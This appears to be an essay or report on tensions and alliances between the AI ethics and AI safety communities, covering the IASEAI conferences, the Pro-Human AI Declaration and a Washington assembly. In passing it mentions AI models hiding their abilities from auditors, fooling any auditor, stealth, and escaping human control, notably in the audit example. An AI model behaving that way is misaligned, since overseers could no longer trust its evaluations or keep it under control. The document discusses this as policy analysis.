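DFKI's *IASEAI‘2026 Conference* describes GRACE, a system that combines ideas in a similar way. Researchers at DFKI, a German AI research centre, and their colleagues surrounded an AI agent with software that lets it choose only among permitted actions. A separate "moral module" determines what is permitted, using rules it learns from a "moral instructor", typically a human, and a "guardian" checks that the agent obeys. GRACE uses containment, an idea from safety research, to enforce ethical rules. But in the researchers' example of an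 AI therapy assistant, patients still have no say in the rules if the only instructor is a therapist.

The researchers presented GRACE at the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which promotes research and policy on both AI safety and AI ethics. The association dates from 2024 and is based in Paris. Its president is Stuart Russell, who defended Bostrom's argument against Etzioni's criticism.

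The first conference took place in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025, just before an international AI summit in the same city. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence update and media planner* (2025) lists Hinton, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and the journalist Maria Ressa among the speakers. Many speakers warned that AI was advancing faster than governments' rules for it. The association ended the meeting with a ten-point call to action for policymakers, researchers and industry leaders, as an attendee recalls in the Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025).

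More than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended the second conference, from 24 to 26 February 2026, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*. Hinton and Bengio spoke, and one workshop discussed how people can effectively oversee current systems and future agents. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes a panel on human values and social norms, where researchers presented work on human rights and democratic values.

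In July 2026 the association published 58 papers in its proceedings. IASEAI's archive groups 25 of them by first author's surname, from Li to Scher, rather than by subject. Judging by their titles, seven of these deal with privacy, bias, mental health or companies' environmental claims. Three deal with the safety policies of leading AI companies, models' capacity for stealth, and an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. Others cover subjects such as self-driving cars and foot complications in diabetic patients.

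The conference included both communities, but mostly in separate papers. Only one of the 25 paper titles, Roytburg and Miller's, mentions both safety and ethics. They welcome the association as a first act of unification but note that its call for papers still put the two subjects in different tracks. They want joint tracks and workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both fields.

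Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship data do not include IASEAI's conferences, so they cannot show whether the association has changed who works with whom. Researchers could test this by classifying participants by community, based on what they wrote before the first conference, and then counting how many later wrote a paper with someone from the other community. Comparing them with similar researchers who did not attend would show whether the conference made a difference.

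### Changing how people argue

Bristow and colleagues suggest that researchers who want to keep the dispute from hardening act as "surprising validators" by saying publicly when they agree with the other side or disagree with their own. An ethics researcher might admit that some recent progress in AI is real, or a safety researcher might criticise colleagues who dismiss discrimination. This could help others who privately agree but think they are alone. Bristow and colleagues also give the example of safety researchers who discourage people from talking about "p(doom)", a common shorthand in their field for the probability of catastrophe, which people on all sides have criticised as unscientific.

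Bristow and colleagues also want people to test disputed claims, ideally with opponents deciding together what evidence would settle the matter. If prominent critics had helped design Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, for example, the researchers might have measured attention as well as worry. Where evidence cannot settle a dispute, Bristow and colleagues would sometimes let the public decide. They cite citizens' assemblies on AI and an OpenAI grant programme that funded experiments in public decision-making. But an AI company that pays for the public's advice is usually free to ignore it.

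According to Bristow and colleagues, some people in the ethics community want safety researchers to acknowledge, before the two groups cooperate, that talk of extinction benefits technology companies, whether or not the danger is real. Researchers who already distrust the companies can easily do this, but it is harder for those who work at Anthropic or OpenAI.

The best-known opponents have continued to criticize each other's camps despite this advice. In 2026 Gebru was still describing extinction warnings as marketing, and Turner accused "AI ethics leaders" of doing nothing about military AI. Less prominent researchers may have become friendlier, but nobody seems to have studied this.

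### Reasons to keep the communities apart

Some people reject the idea of bringing the communities together. Bristow and colleagues think these critics are in the minority, but do not say how they know. Bender is sceptical because she does not think the communities were ever united. Critics also have practical reasons.

The safety community has more money, so it could absorb the ethics community. The organizers of a joint conference might gradually choose speakers and subjects that please their largest donor, even if the donor never asked for this. The Future of Life Institute, which was behind the pause letter, announced a $1.85 million grant to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI five days before the association's first conference (*International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, 2025). The institute made a second grant, of $1.95 million, in July 2026 (*International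 Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, 2026).

Both grants were for general support, so the association did not have to spend them on a particular subject, and the 2026 papers do not suggest that extinction crowded out all other subjects. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI has also joined as an affiliate. Ethics could also absorb safety, since safety papers have been moving towards ethics papers more than ethics papers have been moving towards safety papers. Still, the association could reassure critics by publishing how much of its income comes from each donor and giving both communities equal power over the programme.

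Specialisation is another reason for separation. A researcher who can prove that an agent will stay within set limits may know nothing about employment law, and could spend years learning enough to write a good paper on hiring. Mixed review panels would also include people who cannot check part of the work they are judging. If a safety researcher publishes a tool for looking inside models, an ethics researcher can use it without the two writing a paper together. Rare co-authorship between the two communities may therefore be a sign of efficient division of labour.

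This argument is weakest for problems that neither community considers its own, such as the effects of present software over several decades. Prunkl and Whittlestone say they chose to study the longer-term effects of systems close to today's mainly because other researchers had neglected them. Joint funding would probably do more good on such problems than in areas where each community already has its own experts.

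Better concepts and conferences cannot settle disputes about values. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the examples of whether people owe more to those alive today than to future generations, and whether to help the worst-off first. Someone who puts the worst-off first may choose to work on discrimination even if they accept every factual claim the safety community makes. An organisation with members from both communities could divide its budget between their priorities or look for policies that both can support for different reasons.

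## Joint political campaigns by people who disagree about AI risk

People often support the same measure for different reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement, because the supporters agree on what to do but not why. For example, countries adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights without agreeing on where rights come from.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed that people who work on near-term and long-term AI concerns, roughly the AI ethics and AI safety communities, agree on shared policies despite their differences. They think this approach suits urgent practical problems where the underlying disagreement is unlikely to be resolved soon. One of their examples is limiting technology that lets governments monitor and manipulate citizens. An ethics advocate may want the limit because of what surveillance does to people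 now, while someone who worries about the far future may fear that a government could use the technology to make its values permanent.

They also warn that if the communities quarrel in public, policymakers may treat them as rival interest groups rather than experts. They cite nanotechnology, where a public dispute in 2003 reduced the field to a caricature. They contrast this with the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missiles, who agreed on concrete goals and helped bring about the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. These cases are suggestive, but the American and Soviet governments also had their own reasons to sign the treaty.

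### An agreement on audits

Suppose Ruth fears that an AI system will escape human control, and Marcus represents people rejected for jobs by biased software. Both support a bill that requires independent audits of the most capable models and of hiring programs. Ruth wants auditors to check whether a model hides its abilities, and Marcus wants them to compare rejection rates between groups. Both need auditors who can see a company's records and are not chosen by that company, so they can write one bill without discussing how likely extinction is.

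The bill needs 51 votes in the Senate and has 46. Five senators offer to vote for it if it leaves out hiring programs, because employers in their states object. The deal would still give Ruth everything she wanted but leave Marcus with nothing. Their agreement doesn't cover this case, since they never decided which danger matters more. They could promise each other beforehand to refuse such deals, but Ruth might then have to give up a law she thinks could prevent a catastrophe.

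They could also fall out after the bill passed. Marcus would want auditors to publish their results so that applicants could use them in court, while Ruth would want to keep some results secret in case they helped a criminal. If a model failed its audit, Ruth would want the government to block its release, but Marcus might accept repairs and compensation. If new research convinced Ruth that a capable model could fool any auditor, she would probably stop supporting audits and demand a ban.

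Stix and Maas see these agreements as a stopgap and acknowledge that they are brittle, because partners who have not discussed their reasons cannot tell when the agreement will break down. Two groups that hurry to support one policy may also never have the longer discussion that would have led both to prefer a different one. Stix and Maas think the worst outcome is agreement on a vague principle such as "responsible AI development", which cuts the debate short without producing a policy.

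### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, tried to build a much wider alliance in 2026. In January, it invited about 90 people to a New Orleans hotel and kept the guest list secret from them until they walked into the room, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026).

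The organisers did not invite the big technology companies, whose executives had attended the institute's 2017 conference at Asilomar, California. Emilia Javorsky, a director at the institute, said corporate influence had dominated earlier discussions, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*. Excluding these companies protected the meeting from one common charge of regulatory capture, though the guests included the head of Conjecture, a small AI safety start-up.

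The meeting's programme, published with a draft of the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), lists staff from safety groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and PauseAI US. It also lists people from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the conservative Heritage Foundation, the AFL-CIO union federation's technology institute, and several churches. According to Colin McGlynn's biography in the programme, his organisation, the campaign group Demand Progress, believes that everyone worried about AI is on the same side and that the tensions between AI ethics and AI safety are "counterproductive for both sides".

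The institute released the Declaration on 4 March. The Declaration's principles fall under five themes: human control over AI; limits on concentrated power; the protection of childhood, family and other human bonds; individual freedom; and the duties of AI companies.

The final text has 33 principles. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn counted 34, probably because the New Orleans draft listed one of them, on honest descriptions of what AI systems can do, under two themes. The table sorts the principles by the main concern each serves, although a few could go in another row.

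| Main concern | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, or of humanity's future options | 5 | No superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it; off-switches; no self-replicating systems |
| Effects of AI products and companies on people and society | 15 | Protection of children; labels on AI-generated content; control over personal data; no monopolies |
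| Both | 12 | Independent safety standards; legal liability for developers; no regulatory capture |
| Neither | 1 | No legal personhood for AI |

An institute known for warning about extinction therefore helped produce a text in which only five of the 33 principles are mainly about that kind of danger. But many of the 15 principles in the second row reflect the worries of parents and churches more than the worries of the AI ethics community. They cover chatbots that encourage suicide, emotional attachment to machines, and threats to family life. None of the 33 principles mentions discrimination, policing or data centres.

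Leaving out discrimination probably made it easier to get signatures from both left and right, though the drafters may not have left it out for that reason. Idaho's legislators made a similar trade when they dropped the protection against bias from their bill on court software and then passed it unanimously.

### Who signed and who did not

The signatories include Bengio and Stuart Russell from the safety side, and Meredith Whittaker, who has objected to treating AI as urgent only once it threatens the privileged. Two large unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, signed, as did the president of the National Association of Evangelicals. Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, President Trump's former chief strategist, also signed. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release,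 describes several workshops before the coalition met in New Orleans to ratify the text.

Signing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* commits people to little. According to the Future of Life Institute's published version, the institute wrote the preamble, and signatories agree only "with the spirit" of the principles. The Project Liberty Institute added a note to its signature that some provisions, including those on liability, "will need elaboration". The length of the list also means little, since some names appear more than once on the Declaration's website and one signatory is in seventh grade. Bannon and Rice had supported the institute's earlier call to prohibit superintelligence, so the Declaration did not win them over to that cause.

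Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and Buolamwini are not on the list, and neither are DAIR, the Algorithmic Justice League or the AI Now Institute. None of them seems to have publicly explained why. They may have refused, or nobody may have asked them, since none was on the programme in New Orleans.

Gebru's general views suggest why she might refuse. In October, after winning a Right Livelihood Award for her work on AI's harms, she told Democracy Now! that claims of existential risk were overblown. She regards superintelligence as a sales pitch, while a principle against racing to build it implies that it is possible. She had also criticised the institute's pause letter in 2023. Yet she could probably accept much of the text. The preamble condemns an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity, which is close to what she and Torres have written about transhumanism. If she did refuse,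 she may have objected more to the organisers than to most of the principles.

The ACLU and EPIC did not sign either, although both had staff on the programme. The ACLU's representative oversees its technical work on algorithmic justice, which the principles do not cover. But the Heritage Foundation is not among the signatories either, so a missing signature is not necessarily a protest from the ethics side. Other groups that campaign on present harms did sign, including Public Citizen, Common Cause and the Center for AI and Digital Policy.

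### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

On 15 September, a week after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the institute held a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. Nearly 300 people came, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). The announced speakers included Coxon, union leaders, an archbishop, Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn and the mother of a boy who killed himself after talking to a chatbot, according to Curi's *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (2026).

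Bernie Sanders spoke about AI escaping human control and promised a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. He also hoped that Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. Bannon, who spoke next, said "We're not doomers" and called for curbs on any exchange of chips, technology or knowledge with China. He also wanted AI laboratories to expel all their Chinese staff.

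These demands conflict. Countries that agree to a pause have to verify each other's compliance, and inspectors can hardly do that without exchanging technical knowledge. Removing researchers because of their nationality would also harm identifiable people now, which is the kind of harm many in the ethics community work to prevent.

Sanders and Bannon both complained that a few rich executives were making decisions for everyone, but they drew different policies from that complaint. This is almost the opposite of an incompletely theorized agreement like Ruth and Marcus's, in which people want the same law for different reasons. A shared complaint can attract a large audience, but legislators need a specific proposal to vote on.

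People who disagree about AI risk might find it easier to oppose a bill together, because opponents need not agree on a replacement. The day before the Assembly, Bannon said on his podcast that Congress should not stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, as Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senator Sanders and podcaster Bannon, longtime foes, to urge AI restrictions*. A safety advocate who wants to keep New York's RAISE Act and a civil rights advocate who wants to keep what remains of Colorado's law could agree with him. Their partnership might still fail if Congress offered to protect only some state laws, just as the five senators divided Ruth and Marcus.

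Megan Garcia, who lost her son, has been more explicit in public than most campaigners about which deals she would refuse. She told Curi that parents would not accept a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act, which they have long wanted, in exchange for "a bad AI law".

### Whether the safety movement should broaden

Many people in the safety community used to prefer private meetings with researchers, executives and policymakers. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for a mass movement instead ("normies" are ordinary people outside the community). A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, most of them white men, carrying signs only insiders would understand. Two years earlier, when 17 prominent safety experts were asked about the movement's big mistakes, they mainly complained that its arguments were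 too theoretical and that it was too insular.

Some safety advocates have resisted broadening their campaigns because they fear that everyday concerns would push extinction out of legislation, which is the distraction hypothesis in reverse. Richards and his co-authors argued that work on present harms does not detract from work on extinction, but a legislator who has just passed a law on chatbots and children may well feel that she has dealt with AI. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, thinks voters can hold both concerns. He told *Transformer* that worrying about present problems "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. Polls mostly support him about voters, but they don't show what Congress would do after passing one law.

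*Transformer* also connects the movement's insularity with violence. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about existential risk. The article suggests that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a coalition that could turn fear into political action. One attack is too little evidence to support this claim, and large movements also have violent members.

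The better argument for joint campaigns is that a teachers' union or an association of churches has voters among its members in every district and can ask them to call their representatives, which a research institute cannot easily do. In the institute's own survey, reported on *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*'s website, 89 per cent of Harris voters and 73 per cent of Trump voters chose a statement in favour of human control over one in favour of fast, lightly regulated development. This does not show whether either group would vote for Sanders's ban or Bannon's expulsions, because few people would reject human control in general.

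Some of the principles have the same problem. A company can check whether it labels AI-generated content, but nobody can easily tell whether it is "free from perverse private or authoritarian interests". All the signatories can support liberty and free speech, yet one may want a chatbot to refuse racist requests and another may call the refusal censorship. Stix and Maas warned about these mid-level principles. A narrow draft law, such as one requiring independent testing of chatbots for children, would show much sooner which partners really agree.

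Members of a broad alliance can also lose supporters. A civil rights group that appears beside Bannon may lose the trust of immigrants it represents, and Bannon may lose followers by appearing beside Sanders. If the joint campaign produces no law, they will have gained little in return.

A further objection is that the campaign relies heavily on one funder. The Future of Life Institute organised the New Orleans meeting and the Assembly, wrote the preamble and presented the poll. It also planned to spend up to $8 million on advertisements in five states, according to Hardin. Other members have numbers and public standing, but they would find it hard to continue on this scale if the institute left. The contents of the Declaration count against the suspicion that the institute forced its own priorities on everyone, but a funder can still influence a campaign later by choosing which of the 33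 principles to advertise.

A separate body, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, brings together more than 50 organisations on four continents. Besides campaigning, it aims to coordinate policy, help design AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair", and work with countries other than the United States and China. It draws on groups with different concerns, including Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, AI Safety Asia and the Center for AI and Digital Policy.

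The institute has less control there because it is one of five organisations on the steering committee. The others are the philanthropic Omidyar Network, Project Liberty, Ergo Impact and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. None of the five is a union, a church or a civil rights group. To answer the objection about money, the Coalition could give such groups seats on the committee and publish what each funder contributes.

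### Effects on laws and votes

No law or vote can yet be traced to the Declaration, the Assembly or the Coalition. The closest candidate is the Sanders–Casar bill, which Sanders promoted at the Assembly and announced eight days later. But Rozen reported before the Assembly that Sanders and Casar had already called for legislation to halt dangerous AI development. Their permanent ban also goes further than the Declaration, whose signatories would allow superintelligence once scientists and the public were satisfied.

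Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the Assembly, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). The speeches may have encouraged her, but so may Coxon's resignation or Amodei's call for a slowdown, both in the previous nine days. The House was also due to vote that week on the Ratepayer Protection Act, meant to protect households from higher electricity prices caused by data centres. The Declaration does not cover this subject.

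The people with the most power over federal law had not changed their positions. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX" the day before the Assembly, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that companies, not Congress, should police safety. The Senate had voted almost unanimously to protect state AI laws months before the meeting in New Orleans, so senators evidently did not need this alliance to agree across party lines.

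Researchers could look for smaller effects by studying the institute's advertisements, which ran in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. They could compare how often members of Congress from those states and from similar states sponsored AI bills before and after the campaign. But the institute did not choose the five states at random. It said AI was already affecting their economies, which could have made their politicians more interested in AI even without the advertisements.
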